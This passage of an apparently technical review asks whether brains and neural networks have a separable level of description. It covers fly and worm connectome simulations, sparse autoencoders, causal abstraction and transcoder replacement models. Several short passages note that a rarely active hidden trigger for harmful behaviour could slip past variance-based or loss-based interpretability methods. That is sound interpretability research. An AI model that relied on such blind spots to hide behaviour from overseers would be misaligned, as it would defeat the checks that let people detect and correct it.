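Steven Byrnes objects to the search for separate software. In *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, he compares the brain to a mechanical adder, which carries out an algorithm although it makes no sense to ask which part is hardware and which is software. He adds that algorithms can have inputs and use randomness. The brain's dependence on its senses or on molecular noise therefore doesn't rule out running the same algorithm on a computer. Closure in the usual sense also allows inputs, so a spike-level model doesn't fail the test just because light enters the eye.

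Randomness is a harder case, but it can be harmless, as in a program that estimates π by picking random points in a square and counting how many fall inside the largest circle that fits. With a million points, the estimate is typically within 0.002 of the right answer, whichever random numbers the program uses. A copy of the program can therefore use a different source of random numbers. But if the copy replaced each random number with the average, every point would land at the center of the circle and the estimate would be 4. Similarly, a brain model may be able to replace molecular noise with artificial noise even where an average wouldn't work. The objection to emulation is still serious if small-scale details affect the brain systematically, for instance if the chemistry at a synapse recorded what someone had just learned.

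Byrnes also makes the bolder claim that a fast enough computer with the right program could, in principle, replace about 99.8% of the neurons in the human nervous system and leave the person just as competent. Only the other 0.2% directly sense something or control muscles. A computer could never replace a spleen this way, because a spleen does more than process information. His claim about neurons seems right if physics is computable, but it only requires that a suitable program exists. It doesn't imply that anyone could obtain the program by copying a brain at a particular level.

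The three conditions also combine the question of whether a simulation behaves like a person with the question of whether it is conscious. People could disagree about the second even if the simulation matched everything the person says and does. Sandberg and Bostrom treat consciousness and personal identity as separate criteria of success and mostly set them aside. The evidence from simulated animals concerns behavior and neural activity.

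### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The OpenWorm project of the 2010s combined the diagram with models of ion channels and of the worm's body. BAAIWorm, a more recent Chinese model, adds a loop in which the worm's movements change what it senses. Schons considers both remarkable given their modest funding, but describes the resulting behavior as limited and often inaccurate. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) treats BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behavior rather than of a complete nervous system.

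In 2023 Randi, Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals differed from what the wiring diagram predicts, partly because neurons also release messenger molecules that reach cells they have no synapse with.

This counts against models that use only the wiring, but a modeler could add these messengers and the measured strengths of the connections while still treating each neuron as a unit. The images used to make a wiring diagram show where synapses are, but not exactly how strong they are. A poor simulation of the worm may therefore result from missing data rather than from modeling at the wrong level.

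### Predicting a fly's reflexes from its wiring

The best evidence so far comes from fruit flies. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two models built before the fly's brain was completely mapped. The models covered only 14 to 15% of its neurons, and researchers had to infer the connections. Huang and colleagues used simple neurons in 2019, while Higuchi and colleagues used biophysically detailed ones in 2022. Both models had limited ability to predict the activity of specific cells, so greater detail within each neuron did not make up for the missing data on connections.

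In 2024 Shiu and colleagues simulated about 127,000 neurons from the complete map, with more than 50 million connections. They used point neurons, which correspond to level 4. When a neuron fires, it changes an input g in each cell it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The change is positive or negative depending on the neuron's transmitter. The receiving cell's voltage v then follows

20 dv/dt = −52 − v + g

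5 dg/dt = −g

with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts. The cell fires when v exceeds −45. It follows from these equations that about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting cell fire.

Real neurons differ in all these constants, but the model gives every neuron the same values. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that Shiu and colleagues took most of the values from the literature and found only the strength per synapse by trial and error. They chose it so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. Their results held when they changed it by 30%.

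They then activated simulated neurons to predict which ones drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions. Many brain models lack this kind of evidence from interventions, and the result is impressive for a model without dendrites, hormones or learning. But the experiments tested only which neurons can trigger a reflex, which is much easier to predict than what a fly will do in the next minute.

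Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modeled 64 types of cells in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Each cell was again a single point, but with a continuously varying voltage instead of spikes. They kept the measured connections and trained the network to detect motion in videos by adjusting the unknown properties of the cells and synapses. They didn't train it to match neural recordings, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The approach depends on knowing what a circuit is for, which is fairly clear for motion vision but much less clear for most of the brain.

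### Flies with bodies

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to a published virtual body with 87 joints, and the two exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

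People designed much of the link between the simulated brain and body. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly a few of the brain's output neurons affect walking speed, turning, grooming and feeding, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the simulated legs. The team also attached the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it barely affects behavior. The simulated fly doesn't learn, and it has no hunger or hormones. Eon says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover the fly's full behavior.

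A lifelike walk is poor evidence that the brain model is accurate. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team presented the "digital sphinx," a fly's body controlled by a model of the worm's nervous system. A network trained to imitate real flies translated the worm's neural activity into movements, and the body walked like a fly. Since a worm has no legs, the walking must have come from the trained network. Training causes a similar problem for models such as the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's wiring into a controller for the body. If such a controller works well, it is hard to tell how much of its performance comes from the wiring rather than the training.

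More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fly's nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map has over 166,000 neurons, and that software engineers soon had it running Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement. One plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its author acknowledged that it makes little use of vision and works on only one track, so it fails the standard of matching behavior in new conditions even within the same game.

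In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues published *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, without training the model. They kept every constant from the model by Shiu and colleagues. Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using criteria written down in advance. A pathway passed if it activated its target in the expected way and the effect disappeared when the team shuffled the connections.

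Seven pathways passed, but three of these successes are weaker than they look. One is the sugar reflex, which Shiu and colleagues had used to set the strength of the synapses, although with a different fly's wiring. The other two are steering pathways, which passed because they drove the legs harder on the stimulated side. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from that side, while a real fly turns toward it. The suppression of the sugar reflex by bitter tastes passed even though the team had expected it to fail.

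The failures have fairly clear causes. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump acts on a motor neuron partly through an electrical junction, which the wiring diagram doesn't record. The signal got through once the team added a connection to represent the junction. The steering neurons in a real fly work partly by reducing activity on one side, but the simulated leg neurons were already silent, so there was nothing to reduce. With some background activity added, steering often went in the right direction. Neither repair requires detail below the level of the neuron.

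In the body, the fly had to find 32 odor sources spread over nine walled arenas. The table gives the average number each version found.

| Simulated fly | Sources found, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.3 |
| Shuffled connections | 5.8 |
| Without the mushroom body | 3.5 |
| Random walk | 2.2 |

The mushroom body is the fly's center for learning about smells. The shuffled network kept each neuron's number of connections, so the difference between 30.3 and 5.8 is due to which neurons connect to which. But the network contributed little to steering toward the odor. A hand-written rule compared the odor on the left and right and calculated the turn. The network supplied one number, which set how strongly the odor attracted or repelled the fly. When the team removed the mushroom body and held this number constant in a smaller arena with three odor sources, the fly found all three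 every time.

The network's internal activity was also unrealistic. In a real fly, an odor activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main cells of the mushroom body. In the simulation it activated 68%, and nearly as many stayed active with no odor at all. Minnick and colleagues gave the simulated fly an artificial punishment signal, which weakens synapses from active Kenyon cells. The fly learned to avoid the odor whether or not the punishment came with it. They then cut one class of synapses to 15% of its strength, so that few Kenyon cells were active without an odor. With this change, only flies that had experienced the odor and punishment together avoided the odor. The original simulation found food well, but through the wrong internal process, so it did not emulate that part of the brain.

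The fly models therefore do best when judged on interventions, although only for certain reflexes. The statistics of their activity are hard to judge because, by Schons's figures, recordings cover only about 1% of a fly's neurons. Nobody can check the exact trajectory, since the fly had to die before anyone could map its brain. The results may also be a poor guide to humans. As Mineault notes, flies' brains are very similar to one another and their wiring determines much of what they do, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A model of one fly can therefore make good predictions about another, but a model of one person's cortex would presumably be much worse at predicting what someone else remembers.

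### Choosing the level by testing

Linssen and Koene assume that emulation will succeed and ask how its builders should choose the level of detail. They propose a large set of functional tests. Some compare the firing rates, spike regularity and correlations of the model's neurons with those of the brain's neurons. Others are standard psychological tests of memory, attention, language and planning, along with questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the original person's performance rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

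The tests can guide design because it is easy to change a model and run it again. For example, too long a time step can make simulated neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't, an error that fades as the step gets shorter. If halving the step leaves every result the same, the original step was probably short enough. Modelers could run the same check on the number of compartments in each neuron or the chemistry of its synapses. Linssen and Koene warn that omissions with little effect on their own may have a large effect together, so testing them one at a time isn't enough. They also regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledge that there is no agreement on which tests to include or what scores to accept.

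One way to set a passing score is to test the original more than once. Suppose a person's score on a memory test varies by about 3 points from day to day, while scores typically differ by 15 points between people. An emulation that is 10 points off would pass for a normal human but not for this individual. If it is usually within about 3 points, we can't use the test to distinguish it from the original on another day. The tests would also have to continue long enough to reveal small errors that build up.

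A decisive test of a cut-off would compare two models with a living brain. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity and behavior, including its responses when they silence cells, give it drugs or teach it something new. They would then map the same animal's brain and build one model at the proposed cut-off and another with more detail below it. Each model would have to predict responses that were not used to build it. If both predict these about as well as one recording of the animal predicts the next, the extra detail is unnecessary for those observables. If only the detailed model succeeds, the proposed cut-off is too high. If both fail, the test is inconclusive, because the reason could be missing data or a need for still more detail.

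The larval zebrafish may be the first animal whose whole brain could be tested this way. It has about 100,000 neurons, and recordings can capture around 80% of them. Schons describes ZAPBench, a benchmark in which models predict the activity of more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from their past activity. In late 2025, researchers were still working on a wiring diagram to go with the recordings. Once it is finished, they can check whether a model of the wiring predicts the activity better than a statistical forecast does. Testing a cut-off would also require recordings of how the fish's brain responds to interventions.

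## What scale separation would mean inside a neural network

An artificial neural network poses none of these measurement problems, because its developers have every connection strength on file and can record or change any number inside the network, then run the same input again. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks with brains, economies and the weather for this reason, and points out that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network. But people can't tell from a list of billions of numbers why the network gave a particular answer, so researchers want a much shorter description that still predicts what the network does.

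A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers h′, its activations, from the previous layer's list h:

h′ = f(Wh + b)

The weights in W and b stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. The function f is simple and nonlinear, and often just replaces negative numbers with zero. In a language model, the input is text divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Language models also have attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

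Some of the detail in a neural network's weights doesn't matter. Engineers routinely round the weights from 16 bits to 8 with little effect on the model's answers. But the rounded network has as many weights as before, so it is no easier to understand.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. *How are linear representations learned* (2026) describes a recurring observation that high-level concepts behave approximately like directions in the space of activations. If d is the direction for French and h is the activation vector, the dot product d·h measures how strongly the feature is active. Adding a multiple of d to h should make the network continue as if the text were more French.

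A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that carries out an identifiable step. For example, a model needs a plural verb to complete "The dogs near the gate." A circuit for this might consist of a feature for plural subjects, an attention layer that carries it to the end of the phrase, and weights that raise the probability of "are" over "is."

Individual neurons are usually a poor guide to features because one neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons can have at most n perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular.

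Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three features point in directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along each of the others gives −0.5. Replacing negative readings with zero then recovers the features exactly. If two features are active at once with strength 1, each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active for 1% of inputs, two or more are active together in about 1% of the inputs where any is active. That share rises to 57% if each feature is active for half of inputs.

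A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions dᵢ from a large dictionary, which usually has far more directions than the layer has neurons. Training minimizes

|h − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the strengths fᵢ can't be negative. The first term is the error in reconstructing h, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero.

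Many of the resulting directions correspond to concepts that people recognize. But training favors directions that reconstruct the activations well, and later layers may not use those directions. Greenspan and colleagues add that autoencoders trained differently can produce different dictionaries for the same network, and that a dictionary may miss important features. A dictionary is therefore a proposed macroscopic description, and someone still has to test whether it predicts the network's behavior.

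### Candidates for scale

Unlike the eddies in a fluid, which can be sorted by size, the neurons in a layer have no natural order, since shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change the network's output. Coarse-graining a network therefore requires some quantity other than size to determine what counts as fine detail, and Greenspan and colleagues discuss several.

| Candidate scale | Coarse end | Fine end |
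|---|---|---|
| Variance or kernel eigenvalue | Directions in which activations vary most | Directions in which they hardly vary |
| Dictionary size | A few broad features | Many narrow features |
| Span of text | Topic, speaker, tone | Grammar, single words |
| Depth | Late layers | Early layers |
| Noise level in image generators | Overall composition | Edges and textures |

Variance is the easiest to measure. Researchers record a network's activations for many inputs, keep the directions in which the activations vary most, and drop the rest. A related method uses a kernel, a function that measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. In extremely wide networks, this kernel stays nearly constant during training, and the network's error splits into independent patterns that each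 shrink as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. At t = 1, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 has 0.005% of its error left, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 has 90% left.

This is the closest analogue to the ratio S in the laser, because the eigenvalues are rates. However, they are rates of learning, and a pattern the network learned slowly may still matter after training. In most practical networks, the kernel also changes during training. A cut-off is natural only if the eigenvalues have a gap. Greenspan and colleagues say that such gaps appear and suggest that networks ignore some detail. But if the eigenvalues fell smoothly, for instance as 1/k, the 100th would be only 1% larger than the 101st, and any cut-off would be as arbitrary as in turbulence.

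Dictionary size seems to set how fine-grained the features are. In a small dictionary, one feature might stand for scientists. In a larger one, it may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. For this to be a coarse-graining, each narrow feature would have to belong to one broad feature, and separately trained dictionaries don't guarantee that. "Matryoshka" autoencoders address the problem by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Greenspan and colleagues treat dictionary size as a cut-off that the researcher imposes, but don't think a single setting like this can be the scale itself.

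The span of text over which a feature matters resembles a time scale. A story's topic may matter for a thousand tokens, while whether a verb's subject is singular or plural matters for perhaps ten. But sentences, paragraphs and scenes fill the range in between, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole argument. Language models are also not explicitly trained to separate long spans from short ones, so Greenspan and colleagues caution that ordering features by span need not match ordering them by eigenvalue.

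Depth is the least convincing candidate for a scale. Each layer is trivially closed, because its activations determine everything the later layers compute, but a coarse-graining also has to discard information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a newly initialized transformer, the standard type of language model, almost surely keeps all the information about its input in every layer, if we ignore rounding. Late layers may make some information harder to use without removing it.

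The clearest case is the diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its designers add noise to images in steps and train a network to reverse the process. The noise level sets a length scale. Averaging over a block of n × n pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of n, so with noise of strength 1, a pattern with a contrast of 0.1 stands out only if it is more than about 10 pixels across. As the noise falls, finer patterns become visible. However, the noise level sorts only the details of the image by size. The network typically uses the same weights at every noise level, so a researcher can't tell from the noise level alone which parts of the network to leave out.

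### The scale-aware agenda

Greenspan and colleagues suspect that a network's natural scale, if it has a single one, combines several of these candidates. They distinguish two kinds of renormalization. Implicit renormalization is the simplification a network carries out itself during training or use, as when a diffusion model handles composition separately from texture. Explicit renormalization is what a researcher does afterward with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. Ideally, the tool would follow the network's own scale and stop at the finest structure the network has learned, since anything finer is noise.

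Under their proposal, a researcher starts with a set of features, a scale with a cut-off, and one or more observables with a permitted error. The coarse-graining should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observables, along with a limit on the influence of everything it leaves out. For an observable X, a simple way to write this limit is

|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε

for every change δ that is confined to the discarded directions and stays within a stated range. The range is necessary because a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a network.

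If the observable is the set of kept features in the next layer, the inequality means that the description is approximately closed for one step. The errors then build up over layers as they did over time in a Markov chain. Over 50 layers, the total error stays below 10ε if each layer shrinks the existing error by 10%, but it could reach about 1,160ε if each layer enlarges it by 10%. A tight limit on the error at each layer may therefore not keep the error in the final output small.

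A linear example with two features shows why variance is a risky basis for the cut-off. Let the output be

y = a + wb

where a varies with a standard deviation of 1, b is the feature that the researcher wants to discard, and w is its weight. If a stays fixed, the output can change by |w| times the full range of b, so this is the smallest ε that satisfies the criterion. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error from setting b to zero.

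| Values of b | w | b's share of the variance in a and b | Typical error in y | Largest change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from −0.1 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Evenly spread from −0.1 to 0.1 | 50 | 0.3% | 2.9 | 10 |
| 10 for one input in a million, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 10 |

In the second row, b varies little but has a large weight, so discarding it makes the description very inaccurate. Checking the average error would reveal this, but would miss the problem in the third row. There, b has the smallest share of the variance and discarding it causes the smallest typical error, but b determines the output whenever it is active. A hidden trigger for harmful behavior could work the same way.

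Even in the first row, the shorter description can fail if the observable is a decision. Suppose the network answers "yes" when y is positive. For a = 0.05 and b = −0.1, y is −0.05 and the network answers "no," while the shorter description predicts "yes." If a follows a bell curve, the description gets about 2% of all answers wrong.

Greenspan and colleagues would prefer a strict limit that covers every change, including rare and catastrophic ones, but they consider a probabilistic limit more achievable. If the limit allowed one exception per million inputs, the third row would pass, but a service that handled a billion requests a day would encounter about a thousand exceptions daily. They also borrow the term "dangerously irrelevant" from physics for a feature whose strength shrinks under coarse-graining but which still decisively affects the observable.

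This is a research agenda, and it doesn't yet include a method that meets the criterion for a large model. Greenspan and colleagues propose to start with toy models trained on data whose hierarchy is known, then build a general tool to replace the sparse autoencoder. They acknowledge that a natural scale has to be found largely by experiment and that networks may have nothing like a critical point. The tool could also need too much compute for the largest models, and guarantees that hold in toy models may weaken in real ones.

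### Causal abstraction

Another line of research starts with a proposed algorithm and asks whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their answer on interventions. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

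τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. This is the two-route test for closure, extended to interventions.

A simplified version of their example takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether two pairs are alike in the sense that both match or neither does. The algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. The network has four hidden neurons:

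h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄),  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Its output is |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|, where 0 means "yes." The map τ sets B₁ to true if h₁ = h₂, and B₂ to true if h₃ = h₄.

For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, all four neurons are 0 and the answer is "yes." For 1, 0, 0, 0, the first two neurons are 1 and 0. If an experimenter copies these two values into the first run, the output becomes 1, or "no." The corresponding intervention in the algorithm sets B₁ to false while B₂ stays true, and the answer is also "no." If the network and the algorithm give the same answer after such swaps for every pair of inputs, the results support the claim that the first two neurons play the role of B₁.

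In a network trained on a version of this task, no group of individual neurons played these roles. According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier work found the variables after rotating the space of activations so that each new axis combined several neurons. Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training it to make the swaps agree. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under such interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

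### When the mapping does the work

The definition allows mappings far more complicated than a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, then under fairly weak conditions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

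Roughly, this works because an unrestricted mapping can do the computation itself. It can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and produce activations that make the network give that output. The network and the algorithm then agree on every swap, even though the mapping, rather than the network, implements the algorithm.

Such mappings can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to," which should continue with "Anna." The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, untrained models with random weights agreed with the algorithm in 100% of the swaps, although they could not do the task. The mapping failed on test sentences with names it had not been trained on.

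The test therefore needs a limit, set in advance, on how complicated the mapping can be. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, because they expect a network's features to be directions in its activation space. In a model with 410 million weights, the most flexible mapping scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, while the score of a linear mapping rose roughly as the model learned the task. A useful test should track learning as the linear mapping did, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. A linear mapping may also miss anything the network represents nonlinearly, but allowing more flexible mappings risks finding structure that isn't in the network.

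Requiring the mapping to be linear is not enough either, because a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose one coordinate g records whether a sentence is about a man (−2) or a woman (2), and another coordinate n makes the next verb singular (−1) or plural (1). The network never uses g to choose the verb. A sentence about one man is at g = −2 and n = −1, and a sentence about one woman is at g = 2 and n = −1. If an experimenter swaps their positions along the diagonal between the two axes, the first sentence moves to g = 0 and n = 1, and its verb becomes plural. The experimenter's choice of direction created this effect, but it looks as though the network uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

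They found the same effect for a more plausible feature. Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it represents whether to carry a one. Using a linear mapping, the team found a feature for carrying that passed the swapping test. But when they deleted the two-dimensional space containing it, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. This suggests that the model hardly used the feature for addition, though the result isn't conclusive because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

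Geiger and colleagues accept that even a complicated mapping gives a researcher some control over the network, but they argue that a good explanation must also predict behavior beyond the cases used to find it. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would answer altered versions of a task. They also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the mappings with flexible reversible networks. This was true of only one of the three algorithms for the pair-matching task, and the mappings for the other two came close to perfect agreement.

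The failure on unseen names supports their emphasis on generalization. But a parasite feature can pass a test on new inputs, as the addition feature did, so a good test would also check that the network uses the feature when nobody intervenes.

### How precise an interpretation should be

Causal abstraction can also be approximate, so researchers must decide how much error to allow. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that researchers can interpret a network only at a stated level of precision. At one extreme, they could describe a large language model by a table of which word tends to follow the previous two or three. Such a table accounts for most of the model's improvement in loss over an untrained model. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct next token.

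For instance, an untrained model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. If the table reached 4 and the large model 2, the table would account for 77% of the improvement but miss nearly everything that makes the large model useful. At the other extreme, an exact description would have to include every chance detail of the training data and the random starting weights, and would be about as long as the network.

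Vaintrob also rejects the compromise of explaining everything that lowers the loss. Networks can use their spare capacity to memorize single examples, which might even include a line of obscure fan fiction that appears on a few dozen websites. Memorizing the line would lower the loss on new text that quotes it, but few people would want an interpretation to cover it. Memorized details and general rules lie on a continuum, so a researcher has to choose where to stop explaining.

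The proposed solution is to vary the loss. A researcher picks a loss somewhat worse than the trained network's, then uses training steps with added noise to randomly sample nearby weights with that loss. Vaintrob expects this to remove circuits that use a lot of information for little benefit and keep those that are broadly useful. An interpretation that fails on the original network but works on the degraded one would then be accurate to a known precision.

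Vaintrob admits that loss may not be the best measure of precision and that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, makes losses hard to compare. For safety, a more serious limitation is that loss is an average. If a circuit matters for one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 10, removing it raises the average by only 0.00001. The procedure could therefore erase the hidden trigger in the linear example early on. It seems well suited to finding a network's main mechanisms but not to the strict limit that Greenspan and colleagues want.

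### Whether networks have a privileged level

Trained networks may have no level of description that is best for all purposes. The argument for this resembles Jones's argument about brains. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and ordinary training doesn't separately reward keeping fine details from affecting coarse ones. Different autoencoders also find different features in the same network, and Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that several algorithms can match the same network.

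Some evidence points the other way. Vaintrob notes that a network can often tolerate changes to its weights in many directions, especially when researchers test it on new examples. This suggests that a much smaller set of quantities controls its general behavior. Disagreement between descriptions doesn't rule out scale separation either, since physicists can coarse-grain the same magnet in several ways and get the same exponents. Greenspan and colleagues don't expect a single correct scheme, and they use the observable to decide where to stop coarse-graining. But they concede that there is no fundamental reason for networks to have the fixed points that make different schemes agree in physics.

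If a network has a privileged level, the error should drop steeply as a description gets longer, until the description includes that level's variables, and then flatten out. Without a privileged level, the error should keep falling smoothly. If it were proportional to 1/√n, for example, every fourfold increase in the number of features n would halve it, whether n was a thousand or a million. A researcher could still stop at any n that met the error tolerance, but a stricter tolerance or a different observable would require a different n.

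## How well features and circuits reproduce a model's behavior

The most direct way to test a feature-level description is to rebuild a network's activations from the features, run the rest of the network on them, and compare its output with the original's. If the two agree, the detail that the features left out didn't matter for that output. The test is fairly easy to pass when researchers rebuild a single layer, and much harder when they rebuild every layer, because each layer then receives the errors of the ones before it.

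### Replacement models

Most language models alternate attention layers with layers of ordinary neurons, known as MLP layers. A transcoder is a separate network trained to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoder features gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

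In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest dictionary for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active. When every layer received its correct input, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

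When the small model's replacement ran with its own errors left uncorrected, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. But even if only one token in ten were this uncertain and the two models agreed on all the others, they would produce the same 100-token answer only about once in a thousand attempts.

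### Attribution graphs

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They fix its attention patterns at the original model's values and add to each layer whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, but only for that prompt. An attribution graph shows how the active features and the reconstruction errors, called error nodes, affect one another and the output.

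Two scores measure how much the graph depends on its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or the prompt, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node. If 10% of the input at each step comes from errors, completeness is 0.9, but after four steps the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In one representative graph for the small model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

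Cross-layer features do better partly because they shorten the paths. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version needed only first-layer features. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original network passes the signal from layer to layer, the graph reproduces the answer through a different process. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it then simulates the network without emulating it.

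Interventions test the process more directly. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the activations in both the corrected replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, though they reproduced the next token better. Choosing a dictionary by its outputs alone could therefore mean choosing one that predicts the effects of interventions less accurately.

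The graphs also can't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap with a method that looks for the signals that cause each attention pattern, without using a replacement model. In a companion paper on Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

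### Scores from 2026

The highest agreement reported in 2026 comes from a narrow test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studies how language models store and retrieve information when they work as agents. On its prompts, the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The earlier test, which found 50% agreement, used varied text and deliberately excluded easy tokens, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that the method has improved.

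Replacement scores are somewhat easier to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its features leave 20 to 30% of the variance in the layers' outputs unexplained, and both models are small by current standards. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that classification stays close to normal when transcoders replace only the late layers, but gets worse when they replace all layers for every part of the image.

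A good score may also drop when the network changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited the weights of language models so that they would state one altered fact, then analyzed each edited model with a transcoder trained before the edit. On prompts about the altered fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. On prompts about other facts, neither score changed much. Training the transcoder further on general text didn't restore the score. Its features described the original network and couldn't represent something that the edit changed.

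Some of the detail that transcoder features reconstruct seems unnecessary for predicting the next token. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to adjust the result. This reconstructed each layer less accurately than transcoders do, but produced a next-token distribution closer to the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues had found that features did better than neurons on both measures, though their comparison didn't include the linear map.

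### Is there a natural unit?

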